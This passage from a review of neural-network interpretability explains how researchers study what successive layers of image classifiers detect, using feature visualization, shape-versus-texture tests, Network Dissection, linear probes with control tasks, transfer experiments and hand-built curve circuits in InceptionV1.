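1. Run the photograph through the network, recording which position held the largest value in each pooling neighbourhood.
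2. Choose one strong response in the layer of interest and set all the others in that layer to zero.
3. If this layer ends in pooling, undo the pooling by putting each value back at its recorded position and filling the rest of the neighbourhood with zeros.
4. Apply ReLU, which removes negative values.
5. Apply the layer's kernels in reverse, flipped vertically and horizontally, to turn its channels back into those of the layer below.
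6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each earlier layer, down to the pixels.

The result looks like a small piece of the photograph, with the structures that contributed most to the response standing out. The calculation is close to an ordinary gradient, which measures how the response changes with each pixel, but it handles ReLU differently. The calculation explains one unit's response to one photograph and leaves out the activity of the layer's other units.

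Feature visualization needs no photograph. It starts from an image of random noise and changes the pixels until the unit responds strongly. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, write the goal as finding the image

x* = argmax (a(x) − R(x))

Here a(x) is the unit's response to an image x, R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural, and "argmax" means the x that makes the difference largest. The search resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the pixels change. In practice, Yosinski and colleagues replaced the penalty with an operation r that makes the image slightly more natural after each step:

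x ← r(x + η ∂a/∂x)

The gradient ∂a/∂x lists, for each pixel, how much the response would rise if that pixel's value rose slightly, and η sets the size of the step. The method combines four versions of r. One pulls all pixel values towards the average image, and another blurs the image every few steps. The other two blank out pixels that are very faint or that contribute little to the response.

Without such corrections, the search produces fine, noisy patterns that excite the unit but look like nothing in a photograph. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, suppressed the noise by randomly shifting, rescaling and rotating the image slightly before each of 2,560 steps, so that only patterns that still excite the unit after these changes build up. Stronger corrections give more realistic pictures but make it harder to tell what comes from the unit and what from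 the correction.

### From edges to objects

Zeiler and Fergus trained an eight-layer network on ImageNet. Its first five layers are convolutional. The first layer's kernels can be viewed directly because they are tiny colour images. Yosinski and colleagues describe the first-layer kernels of a similar network as edges at different angles and blobs of colour. The table lists what Zeiler and Fergus saw in the other layers and the width of each layer's receptive field, which follows from the network's kernel sizes and subsampling. The whole image is 224 pixels wide.

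| Layer | Receptive field | What excites the units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 pixels | Edges and blobs of colour |
| 2 | 27 pixels | Corners and other combinations of edges and colours |
| 3 | 75 pixels | Textures, such as mesh patterns, and text |
| 4 | 107 pixels | Parts typical of certain classes, such as dogs' faces and birds' legs |
| 5 | 139 pixels | Whole objects in varied poses, such as keyboards and dogs |

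The growing receptive fields explain some of this order, but not why units with larger fields learn to detect faces and keyboards. Not all late units detect objects. The projections showed that one layer-5 channel responded to the grass in the background of its nine photographs, which otherwise seemed to have little in common.

To check the projections, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across three photographs. The response of the strongest layer-5 channel dropped sharply when the square covered the structure in its projection, so in these cases the projections correctly showed where in the photograph the channel was responding. The network's classification sometimes depended on a different part of the photograph. In a photograph of a car, the strongest channel responded to lettering on the bodywork, while the classification depended most on the wheel.

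Yosinski and colleagues built a tool that displays every channel's response to live video. In layers 4 and 5 of their network they found channels that responded to faces, text, flowers and fruit. One layer-5 channel responded to the faces of people, cats and lions, although ImageNet has no category for faces. They suggest the network learned to detect faces because faces are useful clues to the categories ImageNet does have.

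Olah and colleagues made the best-known pictures, using GoogLeNet, an image classifier also known as InceptionV1. The pictures appear under five headings: edges, textures, patterns, parts and objects. Google Research's announcement of *Feature Visualization* (2017) explains that the network first detects edges, then uses them to detect textures, and so on up to parts of objects. The pictures cannot show that later features are built from earlier ones, because a picture of what excites a unit doesn't show which earlier units it relies on. Early in 2018, Google Research's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* acknowledged that the earlier work was "missing something important", namely how the neurons connect to what the network does in practice.

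### The top of a unit's range

Some of the published pictures are not a fair sample. Yosinski and colleagues say the images in their main figure are "hand picked to showcase the diversity and interpretability of the visualizations". They also released pictures of every channel, as Olah and colleagues did for GoogLeNet, and Zeiler and Fergus chose their channels at random. Readers can therefore look beyond the selected figures, which are the easiest to interpret.

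Pictures for a fair sample of units would still show only the units' strongest responses. Each layer-5 channel in Zeiler and Fergus's network covers 13 × 13 positions, so it produces more than 8 million values over ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, and the pictures show nine of them. Yosinski and colleagues found a layer-5 channel whose nine strongest examples all suggested that it detected dogs' faces. It also responded to flowers on a blanket, although none of the nine examples contained a flower and only some of the synthesized images hinted at flowers.

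A synthesized image can mislead too. One of Olah and colleagues' pictures looks like the top of a dog's head, with two eyes and downward curves. When they synthesized several images for the same unit at once, using a formula that also rewarded differences between the images, some had no eyes and one had upward curves. The unit responded mostly to the texture of fur, and its dataset examples included a spoon of similar colour and texture. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars.

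The pictures show that many units respond very strongly to particular kinds of image, but not what a moderate response means, how a unit affects the network's answer, or whether the pictures help people predict its behaviour.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

If the later layers assemble objects from parts, an image classifier should depend on an object's shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested this with images whose shape and texture belong to different categories, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They made 1,280 of these images from 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures, using a program that repaints one image in the style of another. All four networks they tested had classified the original photographs correctly. Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories.

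The table gives the share of answers that matched the shape, leaving out answers that matched neither shape nor texture.

| | Layers | Shape answers |
|---|---|---|
| People | – | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 8 | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 22 | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 16 | 17.2% |

The pictures that run from edges to objects come from GoogLeNet, yet its answers matched the texture more than twice as often as the shape. The shallowest of the four networks matched the shape most often, so greater depth did not increase reliance on shape here, although the networks also differ in other ways.

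The preference for texture depends on the training images. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer helped identify the object. A ResNet-50 trained on these images chose the shape 81 per cent of the time. The architecture can therefore learn to use shape, but training on the original photographs does little to encourage this.

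### Classifying without arrangement

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, showed how well a network can classify images without information about how small patches are arranged. Their BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 in which 1 × 1 kernels replace many of the 3 × 3 ones. This limits the receptive field to 9, 17 or 33 pixels across while leaving the network about as deep as before. The network scores each patch separately for every category, then averages the scores over the image, so moving a patch would not change the result.

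With 33-pixel patches, each covering about 2 per cent of the image, the network's top five guesses included the correct category 87.6 per cent of the time, compared with 92.9 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50. With 17-pixel patches, the figure was 80.5 per cent, about the same as AlexNet's. The network recognized the tench, a large fish, partly by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers tend to hold the fish up for the camera.

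These results explain why a unit that responds to dogs need not represent a dog as an arrangement of parts. Suppose a unit adds up evidence from fur, eyes, noses and ears wherever they appear. Photographs of dogs contain all of these at once, so they will be the unit's strongest dataset examples. An image synthesized for the unit will also be full of dog features. But a jumble of the same features might activate it just as strongly. Brendel and Bethge point out that five separate wheels would give a BagNet more evidence for a bicycle than a normal photograph of a bicycle would. Distinguishing such a unit from one that represents a whole dog requires images that keep the parts but change their arrangement.

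BagNets show that a network can do well on ImageNet using only local features, but they do not show that ordinary networks work this way. Brendel and Bethge tested VGG-16 on photographs scrambled to preserve local features but not overall shapes. Its accuracy fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 per cent. However, the scrambling method matches statistics of a network's own features, which may have made the test easier for VGG-16. The method also does not work for ResNets.

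Another test suggests that depth does make a difference. Brendel and Bethge masked patches of an image separately and then all together. If a network treats distant patches independently, the effect of masking them together should equal the sum of the effects of masking each one. This was nearly true of VGG-16 for patches more than 30 pixels apart, but less so for deeper, more accurate networks, which seem to use relations between more distant parts of the image. Yosinski and colleagues had seen a hint of this in images synthesized for output units, where beetles had coherent structure across more than 100 pixels.

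### Texture or local shape?

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute that these networks rely on texture in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They argue that the repainted images spread the texture over the background as well as the object, and that the "texture" includes colour and pieces of outline. The people in the original experiment also answered by clicking on icons that showed the categories' shapes, which may have made them more likely to answer by shape.

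Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time instead of giving images two conflicting kinds. They compared networks with 20 people, using 800 photographs. Cutting an image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupts its overall shape, while a 6 × 6 grid also disrupts local shapes. A smoothing filter weakens texture but keeps strong edges. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept.

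| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| ConvNeXt V2, a newer convolutional network | 95% | 65% | 93% |
| CLIP, a transformer trained on captioned images | 96% | 76% | 95% |

The basic ResNet-50 suffered much more from losing local shape than from losing texture. This weakens the claim about texture, but it does not support the idea that the network assembles objects from parts, because the same network kept 83 per cent of its accuracy when the photographs were cut into nine pieces, the largest size used, and shuffled. People kept even more of theirs, so most of these photographs are recognizable without their overall arrangement. The set may be unusually easy, because Burgert and colleagues mostly chose photographs that a ResNet-50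 classified very confidently. Shuffling also adds false edges where the pieces meet, and a 6 × 6 grid adds more.

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also criticizes the scoring. A network that recognizes 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures gets the same score as one that recognizes 80 and 20 per cent. When ordinary convolutional networks could answer with any ImageNet category, their top answer matched the shape in 4 per cent of the repainted images and the texture in 21 per cent, so the score counts only about a quarter of their answers.

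Kim and colleagues built a new test from separate shape and texture images that people and networks can both recognize. The shape images come from categories such as clocks, and the texture images from categories such as strawberries. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 on a scale where 0.5 is neutral, compared with 0.77 on the repainted images. The two figures measure different things, because the new test measures how well a network recognizes each cue alone, not which cue it follows when the two conflict in a single object.

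### Shape in newer models

Researchers can now train networks to choose shape almost as often as people do. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (2025), Lu, Thorat and colleagues report that typical networks choose shape 20 to 40 per cent of the time on the original test. They trained a ResNet-50 on images that began blurred, low in contrast and nearly colourless, then gradually became clearer, to imitate how human eyesight develops from birth to age 25. This raised its share of shape answers from 34 to 90 per cent. A milder version reached 70 per cent and classified ordinary photographs slightly better than the standard network. Most of the effect came from the change in contrast. Training a network to generate images as well as classify them may also help, since *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that generative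 models favour shape much more than traditional convolutional networks do, with large differences between objects.

Whether models trained on very large collections of images prefer shape depends on the test. Kim and colleagues found a clear preference for shape in every version of OpenCLIP and DINOv2 they examined, but OpenCLIP showed no consistent preference on the repainted images.

But a network can prefer shape without representing how parts fit together. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested arrangement directly in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, using pairs of images made from the same 16 square pieces. In one pair, for example, the pieces form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. A network gets credit for a pair only if it recognizes both images. With nine categories, guessing would succeed about 1 per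 cent of the time.

| Network | Both images recognized |
|---|---|
| BagNets | 1–6% |
| ResNet-50 | 17% |
| ViT-B/16, a transformer trained on labels | 24% |
| DINOv2-B/14, a transformer trained without labels | 61% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, a transformer trained on captioned images | 78% |

The best of the 86 models approached human performance. Training on repainted photographs makes networks choose shape far more often, but it had little or no effect on this score. Lu and colleagues got a similar result when they tested models on abstract shapes hidden in scenes. A ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs identified 14 per cent of the shapes, compared with 9 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 36 per cent for one trained on gradually sharpening images. The general-purpose models GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, from 2024 and 2025, identified 12 to 21 per cent.

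Depth does not explain the transformers' differences in score on the anagram test. ViT-B/16 and its SigLIP counterpart have the same number of layers and nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, but they score very differently. Training seems to determine whether a network's layers relate distant parts.

In the models that do well, this happens partway through the layers. Doshi and colleagues measured how similar the activity in each layer of EVA-CLIP, another transformer trained on captioned images, was for two images with the same pieces and for two images of the same kind of object. In the early layers, images with the same pieces produced the most similar activity. Just past the middle, the kind of object began to matter, and by the end it made no difference whether two images shared their pieces. In ResNet-50, shared pieces had the larger effect all the way to the last layer.

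Doshi and colleagues also intervened on DINOv2 by letting each patch of the image exchange information only with patches one or two steps away. The anagram score fell sharply, with the largest drop when they did this in the middle layers. Blocking exchange with nearby patches instead had little effect, so the middle layers depend on relations between distant patches. This result is closer to the traditional account than any of the ResNet-50 results, but the test concerns the arrangement of a whole object, and Doshi and colleagues note that it does not directly test whether a model builds the object out of parts.

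## Counting and decoding concepts in each layer

The anagram test measures one ability, recognizing how parts are arranged, at each layer of a network. Researchers also search every layer for a long list of concepts, either by matching single units to labels or by training a small classifier to detect a concept from the activity of the whole layer.

### Matching units to labels

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the labelling of single units. They assembled images with labels for 1,197 concepts, which include objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to a marked region of the image. For each unit, the method works as follows:

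1. Run all the images through the network and record the unit's response at every position.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5 per cent of these responses exceed.
3. Enlarge each map of responses to the size of its image and mark the pixels above the threshold.
4. For each concept, count the pixels that are both marked and labelled with the concept, and divide by the number that are marked, labelled or both.
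5. Give the unit the label of the highest-scoring concept, if the score exceeds 0.04.

The score is called intersection over union, and a weak match can pass. Suppose the images contain 20,000 pixels, of which the unit marks 100 and the concept covers 100. If eight pixels overlap, the score is 8/(100 + 100 − 8) = 0.042. The unit counts as a detector for the concept, although 92 of its 100 marked pixels lie elsewhere. The overlap is still 16 times the half pixel expected by chance.

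A unit can also match a concept well and still score low. If sky covers 2,000 pixels and a unit marks 100 pixels, all in the sky, it scores only 100/2,000 = 0.05. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off alters the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

### Five layers of AlexNet

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the same work, compared the automatic labels with human descriptions. The network was an AlexNet trained on Places205, a set of 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene, such as kitchens and coasts. People wrote short descriptions of the image patches that activated each unit most, and other people judged whether the descriptions fitted. The table counts the units with an accepted description, sorted by type. The last row gives the share of these units whose automatic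 label people also accepted.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| Units with an accepted description | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
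| Automatic label accepted | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

Colour units fall from 38 per cent of the first layer to 5 per cent of the fifth, while object units rise from 2 to 45 per cent. This supports the general trend in the familiar account, but not its claim that parts come before objects. Object units first appear in layer 1 and part units only in layer 3, where object units outnumber them by about eight to one. But a unit labelled as an object unit may not detect a whole shape, because the objects include roads and sky, which a unit can recognise from a patch of texture. The two object units in layer 1 each receive input from only 11 × 11 pixels.

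The automatic labels depend on the vocabulary. None of the six types covers edges, so the method has to label an edge detector as a texture or a colour, or leave it unlabelled. This may be why people accepted so few of the automatic labels in layer 1, although they accepted 82 per cent of the human descriptions there. A unit that responds to something people have no name for would also go uncounted.

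### Depth, width and training

Zhou and colleagues compared networks by counting how many different concepts had at least one detector in the last convolutional layer. ResNet-152 had the most, followed by DenseNet-161, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. They concluded that deeper architectures seem easier to interpret. The ranking follows depth only roughly, since the 16-layer VGG ranked above the 22-layer GoogLeNet. The last layer of ResNet-152 also has 2,048 units, compared with 256 in AlexNet, which gives it many more chances to match a concept. VGG-16 had the most concepts per unit.

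"Network Dissection" tested width more directly than depth. Tripling the fifth layer of AlexNet to 768 units and removing the fully connected layers considerably increased the number of concepts with detectors, while accuracy changed by only about half a percentage point. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few new concepts. The paper includes no comparable experiment that changed only the depth.

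Training also affects which detectors a network has, even when the architecture stays the same. Networks trained on scenes had more detectors than networks trained on ImageNet, probably because a scene contains many objects. A network trained to add colour to black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors. Batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activity during training, raised AlexNet's accuracy from 50.0 to 50.5 per cent but greatly reduced the number of detectors.

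In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) finds these matches unimpressive. The best examples that Bau and colleagues show score only about 0.3, and their paper does not explain why the cut-off is 0.04. In ResNet, the network with the most detectors, only a small fraction of units exceed that cut-off, and only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit. Up to 37 units share the label "airplane". Freiesleben also requires that removing a unit impair the network's use of the concept, which a matching score cannot test.

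### Rotating a layer

A network's accuracy does not depend on whether its individual units match concepts. Bau and colleagues showed this by rotating the activity of AlexNet's fifth layer, which replaces its 256 units with 256 random weighted sums of all the original units without losing any information.

Two units are enough to see how this works. Suppose a responds to dogs and b to lamps. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives

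u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2

Now u responds to both dogs and lamps, and v responds to dogs only when no lamp is present. Neither responds only to lamps, but the next layer can recover the lamp detector exactly, as b = (u − v)/√2. In general, if a rotation Q turns a layer's activity f(x) into Qf(x), the later layers can apply the reverse rotation Qᵀ to recover f(x) and give the same answers as before.

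After a full rotation, the number of different concepts with detectors fell by 80 per cent. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops. To test whether a network could learn from the rotated activity, Zhou and colleagues froze the convolutional layers of an AlexNet trained on Places365, a similar dataset with 365 kinds of scene, and retrained the layers after them. Accuracy reached 51.9 per cent without the rotation and 51.7 per cent with it.

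The number of readable units in a layer can therefore change without changing what the network can compute from that layer. The count depends on how the layer's information is divided among its units, while the network can use all of that information however it is divided. The experiment also shows that the division is not arbitrary, since training aligned individual units with nameable concepts far better than random directions. A likely reason is that ReLU acts on each unit separately, which makes single units different from mixtures of units during training.

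The rotated layer gives another reason to distrust a unit's strongest examples. One random mixture looked like a consistent head detector in its top images, but it scored lower than the best single unit over the whole image collection.

### Reading a layer with a linear probe

If a concept corresponds to a mixture of units, checking the units one by one will miss it. A linear probe looks for such mixtures by learning from labelled examples. For a layer with activity h, the probe computes

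p = softmax(Wh + b)

where softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts only W and b and leaves the network unchanged.

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a probe after each block of a ResNet-50 to predict the ImageNet category. To keep the probes small, they reduced each channel to a single number.

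| Position | Channels | Probe error |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | 99% |
| After block 3 | 256 | 88% |
| After block 7 | 512 | 76% |
| After block 13 | 1,024 | 51% |
| After block 16 | 2,048 | 31% |

The error fell after almost every block. Part of the fall comes from the growing number of channels, since the probe on the input had only three numbers to use. But the error also fell from 77 to 51 per cent over the six blocks that all have 1,024 channels. Training directly pushes only the last layer to make the categories linearly separable, so the steady improvement surprised Alain and Bengio. The network could be gradually refining one estimate, but combining features into new ones could produce the same pattern.

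Each block computes its output entirely from its input, so it can preserve or lose information about the photograph but cannot add any. The later layers put the information in a form that a simple classifier can use. Alain and Bengio compare this to a photograph of a lion. Its raw bytes contain at least as much information as the displayed picture, but a person would recognize the danger in time only from the picture.

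Probes can also reveal layers that do nothing useful. Alain and Bengio built a network of 128 fully connected layers to classify handwritten digits, with a connection that bypassed the first half. The network trained successfully, but probes showed that the bypassed half carried no useful signal, so the network's effective depth was far less than 128 layers.

### Moving layers to a new task

A layer may separate the categories a network was trained on well but be of little use for others. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, measured this by randomly dividing ImageNet's categories into two sets of 500 and training an eight-layer network on each. They copied the first few layers of one network, froze them, and trained new later layers on the other set of categories. As a control, they froze a network's early layers and retrained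 its later layers on its original categories.

The first two layers transferred almost perfectly. Performance dropped slightly with three copied layers and more with four to seven. The control networks also did worse when the split came after layers 3 to 6, especially 4 and 5, even though their task had not changed. Yosinski and colleagues concluded that neighbouring layers had adapted to each other during training, and that the new later layers could not relearn this adaptation while the earlier ones were frozen. The control networks had nearly recovered by layers 6 and 7, so most of the drop in transfer at those layers came from features that were specific to the original categories.

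This is some evidence for composition, because it shows that the middle layers depend on one another in detail. It also shows why poor transfer does not always mean that a layer's features are specialized. Transfer also depends on how similar the tasks are. Copying all seven layers lowered accuracy by about 8 percentage points when transferring between the random sets, but by 25 when transferring between man-made and natural objects.

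Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and trained all its layers further on scenes to see how single units changed. In the fifth layer, 139 of the 256 units kept their labels. One unit that had detected white dogs came to detect waterfalls. Of the 117 units that changed, 47 switched to a concept with a similar shape, 31 to one with a similar texture and 18 to one with a similar colour. Only 13 switched to a similar kind of object.

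In very deep networks, the later layers can make transfer much worse. *The Tunnel Effect* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2023) reports that in a 19-layer VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, a probe on layer 7 already reached 95 per cent of the network's final accuracy. The remaining layers, which the paper calls the tunnel, mainly drew images of the same category closer together, and this discarded differences that probes needed to recognize other categories. In fully connected networks the tunnel began at the fourth layer whatever the total depth, so adding layers only lengthened it. Training the tunnel still mattered, because performance fell significantly when its weights were reset to their values before training.

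The effect does not occur in every network. In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained 64 image networks and 8,604 probes. They compared each network's accuracy on new categories at its end and at its best layer. On average, VGG networks with 11 layers kept 89 per cent of their best accuracy, and those with 17 layers kept 69 per cent. Training on more categories, on larger images or on randomly cropped and flipped images reduced the drop in accuracy. Among eight widely used networks trained on ImageNet, only the two versions of ResNet-50 showed the effect, and only weakly.

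Some much larger models still have their most versatile features well before the output. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained an image model with 1.9 billion parameters to match pictures with captions. Some of its intermediate layers rivalled leading specialized models at locating objects, judging distances and answering questions about images, but performance usually dropped rapidly towards the output. The drop was smaller for tasks that resembled the training task. Bolya and colleagues suggest that the last layers convert general features into the form that caption matching requires.

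Language models show a related pattern. According to *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026), linear probes for places and dates improve over the early layers and level off around the middle of the network. The depth at which a feature is easiest to read therefore depends on the feature and on what the network was trained to do.

### Baselines and control tasks

A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline, because even an untrained network transforms its input in useful ways. In a small digit classifier that still had its random initial weights, Alain and Bengio found that probe error fell from 8 per cent at the input to 2 per cent in later layers. Most of the improvement came from the first ReLU.

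Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found the same for visual features. They used images of a large letter made of small copies of another letter. From the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, a probe could identify either letter more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 4.3 per cent for guessing. In other images, a probe could identify colour perfectly.

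Random layers are much less useful for real photographs. When Yosinski and colleagues gave a network three or more random, frozen layers, its accuracy on ImageNet categories was close to chance, though they thought better settings might help. In some models, the input is already a strong baseline. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) reports that a linear probe could read several properties of galaxies before the first transformer block ran, so finding these properties in a later layer does not show that the blocks computed them.

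A probe may also learn the task instead of reading the answer from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their probes predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random label, which a probe can learn only by memorizing words. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task.

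| Probe and layer | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units, layer 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The probe with a hidden layer gained only 0.1 points in accuracy but was far better at memorizing. The random-label control also affects comparisons between layers. Layer 1 has higher accuracy but layer 2 has higher selectivity, and Hewitt and Liang suggest that layer 1 may be slightly more accurate only because word identity is easier to read from it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether the probe itself is always responsible for success on random labels, after finding that the probe other tests had ranked as most selective learned them with 74 per cent accuracy.

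A control can prevent a serious mistake in interpreting a probe's accuracy. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested whether a probe with a hidden layer could read the colour of objects from six language models. The correct colour was among the probe's top ten answers 82 to 88 per cent of the time, but the figure for random labels was 88 to 99 per cent, so the high score was not evidence that the probe had read the colour. The control gave a clear result in *Refit the Probe* (2026), where probes read parity from sequence models with at least 99.97 per cent accuracy while control probes stayed at 50 per cent.

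A low probe score does not prove that a layer lacks the information. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes between whether information is present, whether a linear probe can read it, and how complex a decoder must be to read it. It describes work in which a nonlinear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes.

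### Readable but unused

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information is available. Belinkov's review of the method, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), describes a direct test of whether readable information has to be useful. Abhilasha Ravichander, Belinkov and Eduard Hovy trained language models on data in which a grammatical property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. A probe could still learn to predict the property from the models' activity.

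Image networks also retain information that their task does not need. Hermann and Lampinen trained networks to classify images by shape, texture or colour, using images in which the three properties varied independently. Training made the relevant property easier to decode and the others harder, but probes could still decode the others better than chance. A probe that finds colour in a shape classifier may therefore have found information left over from the input.

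Information can also affect a model's behaviour when probes fail to find it. *Steerable but Not Decodable* compared what decoders could read with the effect of adding a direction to the model's activity, for 72 combinations of model and task. In five, the added direction steered the model towards the task even though no decoder could read the relevant information.

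## Tracing connections and switching units off

A probe can show that a layer contains information about wheels, but not that a later unit uses this information to detect cars. To find out, researchers can read the weights that connect a wheel detector to a car detector. They can also switch units off and see what the network can no longer do.

### Reading the weights between two layers

In 2020 a group at OpenAI began a series of articles on InceptionV1, the image classifier used to make the best-known pictures of edges, textures and objects. Those pictures did not show how the units connect. The first article, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), defined a circuit as a set of features and the weights between them.

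A unit in a convolutional layer computes

ReLU(b + Σ wᵢ(d) aᵢ(p + d))

Here aᵢ(p + d) is the activity of channel i in the previous layer, at offset d from the unit's position p, and wᵢ(d) is the weight on that activity. The sum runs over all earlier channels and all offsets the kernel covers. With a 5 × 5 kernel, each earlier channel has 25 weights, which form a square grid. Activity excites the later unit where the weight is positive and inhibits it where the weight is negative. If the earlier channel detects wheels, the grid shows where a wheel has to be to excite the later unit.

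The grids simplify the network a little. Many units in InceptionV1 receive their input through a 1 × 1 kernel that reduces the number of channels, followed by a larger kernel. Olah and colleagues multiply the two kernels together, which ignores the ReLU between them. The method also depends on correct labels for the earlier units. If a unit labeled "wheel" responds to any dark ring, the circuit detects cars by their dark rings.

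### Cars and dogs' heads

One unit in layer 4c, somewhat past the middle of InceptionV1, detects cars. Its weights from a wheel detector in the previous layer are positive at the bottom of the grid, and its weights from a window detector are positive at the top. It also receives input from a detector for car bodies.

In a simplified version, the wheel weights are 2 along the bottom row, the window weights are 2 along the top row, and all the others are 0. A window above a wheel gives the unit an input of 4, while the same image upside down gives it 0. A BagNet would count the wheel wherever it appeared. Because the unit adds up evidence, two windows side by side in the top row would also give it 4. Weights like these make the unit sensitive to arrangement, but they don't guarantee that it responds only when every part is present.

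The wheel and car units are in neighbouring layers, so we can already tell from the weights that switching off the wheel unit would remove its contribution to the car unit. It is harder to know how much that contribution matters compared with those of the hundreds of other channels in the layer, and Olah and colleagues give no figure for this.

A second circuit, for dogs' heads, spans four layers. One set of units detects heads facing left, a mirrored set detects heads facing right, and each set inhibits the other. Later units respond to a head facing either way. Some units along the route detect a head joined to a neck, and their weights favour a head only on the correct side. Olah and colleagues were surprised by this, because the network could have detected "a jumble" of eyes, fur and snout instead. They add that parts of the head also influence the later detectors by more direct routes,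 so the mirrored pathways only partly explain how those detectors work.

The car feature is difficult to follow beyond layer 4c because the next layer spreads it over several units that mainly detect other things, especially dogs. A unit with several unrelated meanings is called polysemantic, and a weight between two such units has no single interpretation.

### Curve detectors, rebuilt by hand

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), the most thorough study in the series, examines ten units that respond to curves in layer 3b, an early layer. The researchers chose curves partly for convenience. Curves are easy to draw and only slightly more complex than edges, whose detectors nearly everyone accepts, and the units are close enough to the input for researchers to trace every connection back to the pixels.

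Each unit prefers curves at a particular angle, and together the ten cover nearly the full circle. One of the researchers sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly a chosen unit had responded to them. Images that produced strong responses almost always contained a curve at the unit's preferred angle. But strong responses were rare, and most images with curves produced a weak response or none. The researchers attributed this partly to labelling errors. When they weighted each response by its size, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the unit's activity. Barely visible changes to a drawn curve could also move the unit's response by several standard deviations.

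The weights show how the network builds these detectors. Layer 3a, just before 3b, contains simpler curve detectors. In the grid of weights from one of these to a 3b unit with the same preferred angle, the positive weights form an arc, surrounded by small negative weights or zeros. The 3b unit therefore responds when the earlier detector finds short pieces of curve all along a longer one. Earlier detectors for the opposite angle inhibit it at every point on the arc. The same pattern, rotated, appears in the other 3b curve detectors, so explaining one mostly explains all ten. Earlier in the network, edge detectors feed line detectors, which feed the curve detectors in 3a.

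This step combines composition with refinement. The 3b units join short arcs into longer ones, which is composition. The 3a units already detect curves, but they also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way. The 3b units do not, so they also refine the previous layer's estimate.

To test the explanation, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, built their own curve detector. One of them set its weights by hand, following the steps above rather than copying InceptionV1's weights. The circuit has about 50,000 weights, but most of them follow from a few rules and their rotated copies. The artificial units responded to drawn curves of many sizes and angles approximately as the originals do, but were less robust to changes in colour and texture. The responses would probably not have matched if the explanation had been badly wrong, but the match does not prove that the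 explanation is complete, since the original circuit also contains many small weights whose role the researchers don't know.

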